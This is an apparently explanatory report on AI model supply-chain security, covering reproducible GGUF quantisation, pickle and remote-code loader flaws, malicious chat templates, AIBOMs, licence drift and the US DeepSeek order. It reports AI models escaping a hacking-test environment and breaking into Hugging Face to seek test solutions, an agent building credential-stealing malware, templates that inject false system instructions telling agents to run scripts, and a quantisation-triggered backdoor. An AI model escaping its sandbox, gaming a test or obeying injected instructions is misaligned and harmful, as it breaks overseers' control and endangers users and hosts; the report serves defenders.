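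That zero was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for recording how the quantising program was built. The build matters because the program divides the weights into blocks and searches for the scale that best fits each one. Depending on the build, it may calculate a × b + c with one rounding step or two. When two scales are nearly tied, the difference in rounding can change which one the program chooses, and therefore which numbers it stores. This doesn't make the model worse. In one test, the two versions of a model scored 10.750 and 10.744 on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the difference was within the noise. But their hashes did not match, and a firm that saw only the mismatch could not tell whether someone had tampered with the model.

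With more information, the comparison often works. Liu and Tsai took two files from each of four repositories by the same uploader. They reproduced one of the eight exactly using the details on the model cards and the files that the uploader had published. When they added the build setting and the exact way the uploader had stored each part of the model, they reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors. They also needed the uploader's calibration file, which the program uses to identify the weights that matter most, because their attempt to recreate one gave slightly different values. Uploaders could thus make their copies checkable with little effort. An exact match would still offer no protection if B was malicious, because the copy would be malicious too.

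### If someone breaks into the hub

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. The agent ran code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) stated that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and they escaped the test environment to look for the test's solutions on Hugging Face.

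In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts). Later that month it published a technical timeline, which Willison (2026) identifies as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the test or a related one. The only customer records it read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face reported no effect on any other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

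By Hugging Face's account, the agent read five datasets, and nothing indicates that it altered any model or dataset. The company described its container images and published packages as "verified clean". For public models it made the weaker claim that it had found no evidence of tampering, which is understandable for a site of that size. Still, the agent had reached the company's source-control systems, so a user might reasonably want a check that does not depend on Hugging Face's logs.

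Whether a user can make this check depends mostly on what they saved beforehand. If the clinic firm recorded C's hashes in June and kept them on its own computers, it can download C again and compare the new hashes with the old ones. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since June, regardless of what happened on the servers. A publisher's signature can help even a user downloading the model for the first time, as long as the signing key is kept outside the hub and the user knows which signer to expect. An attacker would then need more than control of the hub to forge the signature.

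A hash copied from the hub's own page on the day of the download doesn't protect against an intruder who can replace files there, since the intruder can probably replace the hash too. A "verified" label has the same weakness, as does a pinned commit if the firm merely requests it and trusts the server to send the matching files. A user with no earlier hash and no signature could compare the file with a copy that someone else downloaded before 9 July.

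Stolen credentials create another problem, and Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. A thief with a publisher's token could upload a new version of a model, and the commit would look normal. Users who had pinned an earlier version would not receive it. Other users would have some protection if they refused unsigned versions and the publisher signed with an identity separate from its hub account.

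### Safety, honesty and age

A valid signature links a file to its signer but doesn't show that the file is safe. HiddenLayer cites the malicious SolarWinds update, which had a valid signature, to explain why firms should still scan signed models. Liu and Tsai similarly note that someone who puts a backdoor into a quantised copy of a model can sign it just as validly as an honest uploader can.

Signing a model does not make its description true. If C's uploader had falsely labelled it a copy of B, the manifest would protect the false label too. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let OMS signatures carry details such as training-data sources, but these would still be the publisher's claims, and confirming them would take evidence from the training process.

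Medical software can stay in use for many years, but its signature is reliable only while the mathematics behind it remains secure. In December 2026, The Record's article *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* reported that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders cannot yet tell which signature methods, if any, the discoveries weaken.

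If someone learned to forge today's signatures in 2030, a signed manifest dated 2026 would prove little by itself in 2031, because the forger could have backdated it. Evidence shown to have existed before 2030 would still be useful. If the clinic firm checked C's signature in 2026 and stored the hashes safely, it could keep comparing files with them for as long as SHA-256 remained sound. A transparency log entry would also help if independent parties had kept copies of the log from that time. Because an OMS signature is separate from the model, a publisher can re-sign an old release with a newer method without changing the weights, provided it does so while people can still trust the first signature.

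## Loading a downloaded model without running an attacker's code

The fake Privacy Filter stole passwords only if the victim ran a script that came with it. Some malicious models don't require that extra step, because the ordinary command for loading a model can run the uploader's code. That code gets the same access as the person or service loading the model, so on a company server it can often read passwords and cloud keys.

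### Pickle files

Many model files, especially older ones, use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which Python carries out as it reads the file. Some instructions call a function by name. These calls normally reassemble the model's weights, but an attacker can use them to run system commands, and can put genuine weights afterwards so that the model still loads.

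In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reported two such models to Hugging Face and named the technique nullifAI. The files opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The hub's scanners had not flagged them. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, two of the scanners found no problem, and Picklescan, which searches pickle files for dangerous functions, apparently did not recognise the file as pickle.

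The likely reason was the compression. PyTorch, the library most model developers use, normally packs its pickle files in a ZIP archive, but these were in 7z archives. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them either, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than a real attack.

The researchers also found a weakness that did not depend on compression. Both pickle files broke off with an error shortly after the malicious commands. To test the effect of such an error, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that writes a text file to disk, and a copy with one wrong byte just before the end. Picklescan flagged the intact version, but on the broken copy it stopped with an error and did not report the dangerous function. Python ran the broken copy's instructions in order and wrote the text file before it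 reached the bad byte. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

### What safetensors and GGUF change

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid this problem. A safetensors file starts with a list giving the size and position of each table of numbers, and the rest of the file contains the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that reads the file correctly has nothing to execute. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, adds that the loader rejects a file if the listed tables do not exactly fill the space after the list, which leaves no room for an extra program at the end.

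GGUF, the format of the clinic firm's model C, also stores weights as plain numbers. It keeps the model's settings, tokenizer and chat template in the same file. Programs that read GGUF ignore anything after the last table, so an attacker can append a whole program without affecting how the model loads. The attacker still needs another way to launch that program, because it cannot start by itself.

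Both formats also depend on the program that reads them having no serious bugs. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte GGUF file as malware. The uploader replied that the file demonstrated a missing check in a Python program for reading GGUF files, and the user withdrew the report.

Converting a model to a safer format does not remove bad behaviour from its weights, and can bring it out. *Mind the Gap* describes a way to train a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it to GGUF. The attack uses the small rounding errors from quantisation. If the makers of B had used this attack, an honest volunteer could have produced a harmful C without knowing it, and tests of B would have found nothing.

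### Custom model code

Some models have a design that the loading software does not recognise, so their publishers include Python files that describe it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs those files only if the user sets trust_remote_code to True. The user is then running a program supplied by whoever uploaded the model. Datasets can also carry code. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the July break-in at Hugging Face exploited two flaws, a remote-code dataset loader and a template injection in a dataset's configuration.

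JFrog, a software-security company, found an attack of this kind on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how a new account published a supposed fine-tune of Meta's Llama that contained a credential stealer and no usable weights. The configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, two pickle files held the same code, and the chat template tried to break out of the program that processes it. The default settings of current PyTorch and Transformers versions block all three. But some model servers process templates without those restrictions and would have been vulnerable to the template attack.

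JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model, but has not identified the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and posted its API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and therefore no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

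Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Two of the repositories were fake models, nine were malformed repositories for probing a tokenizer loader, and the other two appear to have been for collecting stolen data.

The stealer sent what it found to a Hugging Face repository, using an access token built into the code. Blocking all internet traffic except to Hugging Face would therefore not have stopped the theft.

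### A flaw in the library's own protection

Leaving trust_remote_code off should prevent an uploader's code from running, but from August 2025 to March 2026 it did not protect some users of Transformers. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, which let an attacker run a program on the user's machine by adding one line to a model's configuration file.

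Transformers copied every field of that file into its settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One internal field selected a kernel, a compiled routine that speeds up part of the model's calculations. If that field named a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded the repository and ran its code without prompting the user. The developers had protected the public version of the field but missed the internal one. The model then loaded normally, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

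The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2, but only where an optional package called kernels was also installed. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the roughly 27 weeks before the fix. The optional package had about 1.7 million downloads in that period, which is probably a better guide to how many installations were exposed. Even that figure probably overstates the number of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security argues that the exposed machines were unusually valuable, since servers with graphics processors are the most likely to have the package. It describes no attack that used the flaw.

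Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, ten days after Pluto Security's report. The public vulnerability record did not appear until 24 May, and until then the only notice was a brief mention in the release notes. A firm that waited for an advisory before updating would have kept the flaw for those 81 days. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, now includes advice to upgrade. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs. A firm that pins its loading library should therefore update it on a regular schedule as well as watch for advisories.

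Researchers have found other gaps in these protections:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns the Transformers loader for LightGlue, an image-matching model. The loader took the trust_remote_code setting from the model's own configuration, so an attacker could switch it on.
- CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes a milder flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. Transformers saved the uploader's code to disk before asking for consent, although it still would not run the code without it.
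- PyTorch has a restricted mode, weights_only, that is meant to make pickle files safe to load. Pluto Security points to a flaw disclosed in April 2025 that let a crafted file run code even in that mode.

Pluto Security recommends treating every model load as if it could run code, whatever the settings. Given this record, that is a reasonable assumption.

### Chat templates and the Malspark scan

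The chat template is a small program. It can add text to a conversation without that text appearing in the chat window, and it does not have to break out of any restrictions to do so. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* considers a correctly converted GGUF file that works well but whose template subtly changes the model's behaviour.

Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated the attack in July 2025. It also found that an attacker can make the hub's page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a malicious one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, did not classify this as a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet the models.

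The method appeared in real attacks in November 2026. On 26 November, Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. All five contained GGUF models, and by the next day they had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them, both advertised as uncensored. Each had a Windows trojan after the last table of weights, in a part of the file that loading software does not read. On 26 November the account changed the templates so that each model began every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it unpacked the trojan from the model file and started it.

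The other three came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with command-line access might then run the script without further action from the user. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the trigger as "What is", so almost any user would have activated the attack.

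The download total does not show how many people were harmed. ThreatRoundup attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two trojan models, and copies from before 26 November contained the trojan but not the command that launches it. Someone who pinned an earlier version would also have kept the old template. The total had risen to 2,807 by a later check mentioned in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

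KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed part of the finding. It found that by 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another source of models for personal computers. The model's hash matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's report.

### Five malicious models or 51,700 flagged ones

Scanners flag far more models than the five Düzgün counted. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than 4 million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. That is roughly 1.3% of the models examined, and more than 10,000 times Düzgün's count.

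Much of the gap arises because the counts include different things. A malicious file is one made to do harm. Software is vulnerable if it has a flaw that a malicious file could exploit, whether or not anyone does. Transformers had such a flaw. A file in an unsafe format, such as pickle, could contain harmful code but may contain only weights. Protect AI's total of unsafe or suspicious issues is therefore not a count of attacks, and a firm that treated every issue as an attack would reject many harmless models.

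Even model files that run unexpected code are often not attacks. In 2024 JFrog found about 100 such models on Hugging Face, and most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024). *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 20% of the models opened a reverse shell, but that many seemed to come from a South Korean research network and may have been researchers' work.

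On the other hand, five is too low as an estimate of all the malicious models on the hub. Düzgün's five are all GGUF models, and Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the rate among those is about one in 45,000. The scan also covered only one day. Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's repositories two days earlier, and a larger campaign peaked a few days later. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found at least 201 model repositories and 3,501 Spaces in that campaign. Some of the repositories were empty and others held fake pages, while the malware was on an outside website, so whether they count as malicious models depends on the definition.

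For someone choosing a model, the average rate matters less than where the model comes from. Little-known accounts offered the five models in Düzgün's scan as uncensored or as tools for security work. A model from an established publisher's confirmed account is probably much safer than average, and a copy from an unfamiliar uploader is probably less safe.

### What scanners miss

Scanners have missed several of these attacks. The hub's tools flagged neither nullifAI model, and l33tdawg reports that Hugging Face had detected none of the roughly 100 models JFrog found in 2024. Faisal reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live GGUF files in Düzgün's tests.

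Most of the misses have a simple technical cause. Picklescan checks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and ReversingLabs cites researchers at the security company Checkmarx who found functions that could run code but were missing from the list. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in a repository without pickle files. One of the Mir2k models had half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which defeats a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

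These cases became known because someone eventually caught them, so they can't be used to estimate how often scanners miss malicious files. Measuring that rate would require a large set of known malicious files, including some built to evade the scanner. For now, a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe, especially if the uploader could have tested it against the same scanner first.

### Precautions, in order

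If a publisher offers both pickle and safetensors, the firm should use safetensors. If only pickle is available, someone has to load the file once to convert it, and loading it can run an attacker's code. The firm should do the conversion on an isolated machine, with PyTorch 2.6 or later and weights_only on, and wipe the machine afterwards. It should also record the converted file's new hash. Everyone who then uses the converted file avoids the pickle risk.

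**Leaving remote code off** stops attacks that rely on Python files in the repository, as long as the loading library is up to date. If a model needs custom code, someone should read the code first and pin the commit they reviewed.

The firm should first download the files and check their hashes, then load them separately in a container or on a machine with no network connection and no credentials. Malicious code may still run there, but it will have no credentials to steal and no network through which to send data out. This is the most useful precaution against undiscovered flaws. If the loading machine must have access to Hugging Face, ThreatRoundup advises allowing downloads and blocking uploads.

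The restrictions used to isolate a model during testing have to stay in place when the model goes into use, because a phrase the testers never typed can trigger a malicious template. Nobody should run a command only because a model printed it, since a harmful command does its damage on the computer of whoever copies and runs it.

**File scanning.** Scanning comes before the first load, but it deserves less trust than the other safeguards. It is mainly useful for catching known attacks with little effort. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files without running them. It can also write a clean copy with the same weights, although a signature on the original will not match the copy.

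| Attack | Safer weights format | Remote code off | Isolated loading | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in a pickle file | Stops it | No effect | Limits the damage | Catches known patterns |
| Python files beside the weights | No effect | Stops it | Limits the damage | May catch it |
| Configuration that exploits a loader flaw | No effect | May fail, as in CVE-2026-4372 | Limits the damage | Only if the scanner checks for that flaw |
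| Instructions in a chat template | No effect | No effect | Helps only if it continues in use | A template scanner may catch it |
| Program appended to the weights | Safetensors stops it; GGUF does not | No effect | Limits the damage if someone starts it | A GGUF scanner may catch it |
| Backdoor in the weights | No effect | No effect | Limits what the model can reach | No effect |

For model C, the clinic firm has no pickle file to convert and needs no custom code. The main risk is the template inside the GGUF file, which may differ from the chat_template.jinja beside it and from the one the hub displays. A template is usually short enough for a programmer to read, and anything in it that adds instructions or reacts to particular phrases needs an explanation. The program that runs C in each clinic needs the patient's notes to write a letter, but it doesn't need the internet or a command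 line, so the firm can block its access to both.

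## Recording what a system contains, and what the rules require

The clinic firm now knows which account published model C, the hash of each file and which packages load it. If those facts stay in one engineer's notes and someone reports a fault in model B a year later, the firm will struggle to work out which products contain that model.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's packages with their versions, licences and dependencies. For each model, an AIBOM can also record the base model, the training datasets, known limitations and links to papers or source code.

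The model card may also contain some of this information, but it is prose written for a person deciding whether a model suits a task. An AIBOM puts each fact in a fixed field, so a program can search thousands of AIBOMs for every system that contains B. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, treat the card as an important source for filling in an AIBOM, so gaps in the card usually become gaps in the AIBOM. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a card, and that the median card was about 238 words long.

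The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both were designed for ordinary software and later added fields for AI. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component, with model-card fields attached and a separate "pedigree" entry for its ancestors. Since version 3.0, SPDX has described models and datasets as separate elements connected by labelled links such as "trained on", which is convenient when a model's lineage has many branches. For a single downloaded model, the choice matters little, and a firm can reasonably use whichever format its existing security tools support.

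### An AIBOM for model C

Here is what the clinic firm might enter for C. The details are invented, like the model.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| File and version | model-c-q4.gguf, at the pinned commit | Checked by the firm |
| Hash | 7b1e90c4…d2a8 | Computed by the firm |
| Tokenizer, configuration, chat template | Three files, each with its hash | Computed by the firm |
| Loading software | Packages and hashes from the lockfile | Checked by the firm |
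| Supplier | The uploader's hub account | Account checked; the person behind it is unknown |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Uploader's claim |
| Parent | Model B, quantised to 4 bits | Uploader's claim |
| Exact version of B | **Cannot complete** | C's page names B but no commit |
| Quantising program and build | **Cannot complete** | The GGUF file does not record the build |
| Parent of B | Model A | Claim by B's makers |
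| Fine-tuning data for B | Dataset D, "public web text" | Claim by B's makers, with no version or hash |
| Training data for A | **Cannot complete** | A's maker has published only a general summary |
| Other models that generated training data | **Cannot complete** | Nobody mentions any |
| Known limitations of C | **Cannot complete** | B's card describes B before quantisation |

The firm could check only the files on its own computers. For C's ancestry, it relies on what strangers chose to write down, and those records become sparser with each step back.

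The firm should write "unknown" in the fields it cannot complete. If it leaves the field for other models blank, a colleague may later read the blank as "none" and tell a customer that no other model contributed to C. The third column is also worth keeping, because without it the database entry "Model B" looks as reliable as a hash that the firm computed itself.

### How complete the lists are

Erfan and colleagues tested how much of an AIBOM a tool could fill in automatically. They collected the records of 2,942,466 Hugging Face models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each of those. The generator reads the model's public page and files, writes a list in CycloneDX format and gives the list a completeness score out of 100.

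| Field | Share of lists that included it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a version-controlled repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | 0% |

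Nearly every list had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

Poor documentation may not fully explain the zeros. Many model cards have a section on intended use, so it is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 models had one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the generator's extraction may affect which fields appear. The choice of fields may also have contributed, since several of the empty ones, such as "autonomyType" and "informationAboutTraining", are names from SPDX's AI fields, while the generator writes CycloneDX. The figures for datasets and limitations are better evidence of poor documentation, because the generator found that information for thousands of models.

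About 65% of models with a linked paper also declared a dataset, compared with 35% of models without a paper. A licence was a less dependable sign of careful documentation. Among models that had both a paper and a dataset, 84% of the unlicensed ones listed technical limitations, compared with 37% of the licensed ones.

The average score was 54.3, but this overstates how well the models were documented. The required fields earn 20 points, and the generator fills in details such as the list's format and serial number itself. Model-card information could earn 30 points but earned about six on average. The lowest score was 46.6, so a model with almost no documentation still gets nearly half the points. The highest was 68.7.

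A completeness score also doesn't measure whether the entries are true. If the uploader of C had named the wrong parent, the AIBOM would have scored the same. The fake Privacy Filter, with its copied model card, would probably have scored about as well as the real one. Many of the 269 models that reached the top score were GGUF copies of well-known models, the same kind of file as C, with the same uncertainty about who made them and how.

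Erfan and colleagues advise users to look at individual fields before relying on an AIBOM for an audit or a security review. That seems right, and only a few fields are useful for security. The firm needs the hash, the exact version and the parent far more than a figure for energy use, although a missing energy figure also lowers the score. To check whether an entry is true, the firm has to test the model or obtain signed records from the training process.

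### What uploaders declare about parentage

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent in a field called base_model. The hub turns the entry into a tag that also records how the two models are related. For example, a tag beginning "base_model:finetune:" links a fine-tuned model to the one it came from. The field is optional, and the entry is only the uploader's claim.

A Python package in a registry has to declare the other packages it needs, or the installation fails. A model file already contains all its weights, so it runs even if its parent model isn't named, and the uploader has little practical reason to fill in the field that names it.

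Only about 27% of the hub's models appeared in the family network that Wei and colleagues built from declared links. The other 73% had no declared parent and were not declared as the parent of another model. Some of these were trained from scratch and have no parent, so 73% is not an estimate of how many models have an undisclosed parent. Commercial products can also lack this information. The maker of the coding model Composer 2, for example, did not at first disclose its base model.

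Even where a model's parent is known, the record may not show how the model was derived from it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were empty. They tried to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file, which is hard to leave out because the Transformers library needs it to load the model. People who adapt models tend to change this file in regular ways. For example, fine-tuned models often lose general settings for text generation, and quantised models gain settings that describe the quantisation.

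With the predictions filled in, the number of family chains whose steps could be traced rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning became the most common pattern, so uploaders had apparently been under-reporting it. The method takes little compute, and a hub could sensibly use it to suggest entries when someone uploads a model. But it can only predict what an uploader would probably have written. This is a serious limit for licences in particular, because a licence is permission from the rights holder and can't be inferred from a configuration file.

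### Licences that loosen on the way down

Suppose A's licence forbids commercial use, but the uploader of C has labelled it "Apache 2.0", a permissive licence that allows commercial use. The clinic firm reads C's page and concludes that it may sell a product containing C. The firm may be wrong, because the uploader generally cannot grant rights that A's maker kept.

This kind of change seems to be common. Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with their fine-tuned children across 1.86 million models and found that licences tended to move from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences require anyone who shares a modified version to use the same terms). For example, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tended to be upstream of models under Apache 2.0. Some of the new licences departed from the parent's terms. The researchers suggest that developers'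 preference for open licences outweighs the pressure to comply with the original ones. But developers who chose licences carelessly would produce much the same pattern, since Apache 2.0 and MIT, another permissive licence, make up over 60% of the licences that uploaders report.

Ajibode and colleagues found incompatible terms in 34.8% of the licence sequences they could trace, and in 36.8% after filling in the missing entries. The most common conflict was a non-commercial licence followed by a commercial one. These percentages match 87 of 250 and 154 of 419 distinct sequences, so they appear to count distinct sequences rather than models. A sequence shared by thousands of models would count once, as would one found in a single model, so the share of models with a licence conflict could be well above or below a third.

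Laufer and colleagues found that model cards also became shorter from parent to child and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. So the model a firm downloads, often several steps from the original, tends to have the least informative card. For C, the clinic firm should also read the cards and licences of A and B, and record all three licences in the AIBOM.

### What laws and guidance ask for

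None of the laws described here requires the uploader of C to supply the missing entries, but several require someone in the chain to keep or publish part of the information.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models, which would include A, to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the content used for training. For models already on the market at that point, the deadline is August 2027. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover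 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, the clinic firm should get some information about A and probably none about C. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Quantising and most fine-tuning use a tiny fraction of that. The training summary is also too general to show whether a particular web page was in the data.

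The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on firms that sell products with software in them. As adopted in 2024, it requires the manufacturer to draw up a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. The list has to cover at least the top-level dependencies. That is a low minimum, and such a list could have left out LiteLLM on FutureSearch's machine, because a plugin had brought it in. The Act is written around software components, so it is less clear whether a manufacturer has to list weights and datasets, but a firm that wants to trace defects should list them anyway.

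California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data (data that a model generated). Unlike the EU's threshold, its definition of a substantial modification includes fine-tuning, so the law could apply to the makers of B if they offer it to Californians.

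Official guidance goes further than these laws, but it isn't binding. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to identify everyone who supplies, distributes or subcontracts for an AI system, and to write security requirements into contracts. It also advises them to ask about AI features that vendors add to products already in use. This is good advice because a firm can acquire a model through an ordinary software update and never list it anywhere. In October 2025 the agency described AIBOMs as still emerging. The G7 countries have been working on what AIBOMs should contain, but that work creates no legal duty by itself.

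Contracts will probably be more effective than guidance where a firm has a supplier it can bargain with. The clinic firm could require a paid vendor to name every base model and report changes, but it couldn't require the same of a volunteer who shares models on a hub.

### The US order on DeepSeek

Under most of these rules, a missing parent is a documentation gap, but for suppliers to the US government it can now determine whether a product is allowed.

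On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, and to stop buying them. It published the order on 20 October. (CyberScoop dates the secretary's letter to 26 June, but several other accounts give July.) The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) quotes terms that ban purchases from DeepSeek and its affiliates. The instruction to remove products also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that agencies may not buy such third-party services either. Whether the purchasing ban covers third-party products hardly matters to a vendor, since an agency would have to remove them as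 soon as they arrived.

Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clauses must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied any such product, or used one while doing the work. If they find one, they have three business days to report it.

The order does not stop private businesses and individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Military and intelligence systems come under separate orders. The civilian order is broader because it includes products built with DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days from the date of issue to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). By that account, the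 period ended in September, about a month before the public, including most contractors, could read the order.

The hard part for a contractor is the phrase about third-party products. It clearly covers a tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's service, and it seems to cover one that runs DeepSeek's weights on the contractor's own machine. Models derived from DeepSeek's are harder to classify. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model from the American company NVIDIA, which documents it as a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made that earlier model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. NVIDIA's model quite possibly counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations", because DeepSeek trained an earlier version of its weights. If a model's makers used DeepSeek only to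 write some of the training examples, the wording could support either answer, and the contractor may have no way to find out that they did so.

### The case for restricting by origin

CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* describes the secretary's letter, in which the department's main argument is that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide power to obtain it. A federal employee who pastes a sensitive document into the company's app may therefore be handing it to a foreign state. This is a strong argument against using the hosted service, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

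The department also argued, on weaker evidence, that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. According to International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iOS app. Those vulnerabilities are a good reason to remove the app, but they are not evidence about the models' weights.

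A better argument for caution about the weights is that nobody can inspect them and rule out a backdoor. A buyer therefore has to rely on other evidence, and for a government buyer, it is relevant whether a foreign government could compel the supplier. A rule based on origin is also fairly easy to apply when the publisher's name is on the product. If the rule covered only DeepSeek's own products, a reseller could get around it by changing the name.

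### What a country label misses

One objection is that the data argument does not apply when an agency runs the model itself. If the weights are on the agency's own server with no outside connection, DeepSeek receives no prompts and cannot change the model. Chang and colleagues call a label "overinclusive" in cases like this. CyberScoop writes that some of the department's privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

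The label can also fail to show what it is meant to show. NVIDIA, an American company, documents that it built some of its Nemotron models on Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights. Chang and colleagues, from the networking company Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, studied whether those origins could still be detected after NVIDIA had trained the models further and released them under its own name.

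For each Nemotron model, the researchers used two methods to find the most similar models in a catalogue, then counted how many of those were Qwen models. Cisco's method, which compares the weights directly, selected the 15 nearest of 184 models. VAIL's method, which compares how models respond to a fixed input, selected the 100 nearest of 1,159.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
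|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents. When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random 100,000 times, an ordering that strong came up once with VAIL's data and never with Cisco's. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, did not have more Qwen neighbours than expected from the catalogues. The pattern looks real, but the statistics probably overstate the amount of independent evidence because some of the Nemotron models are close variants of one another.

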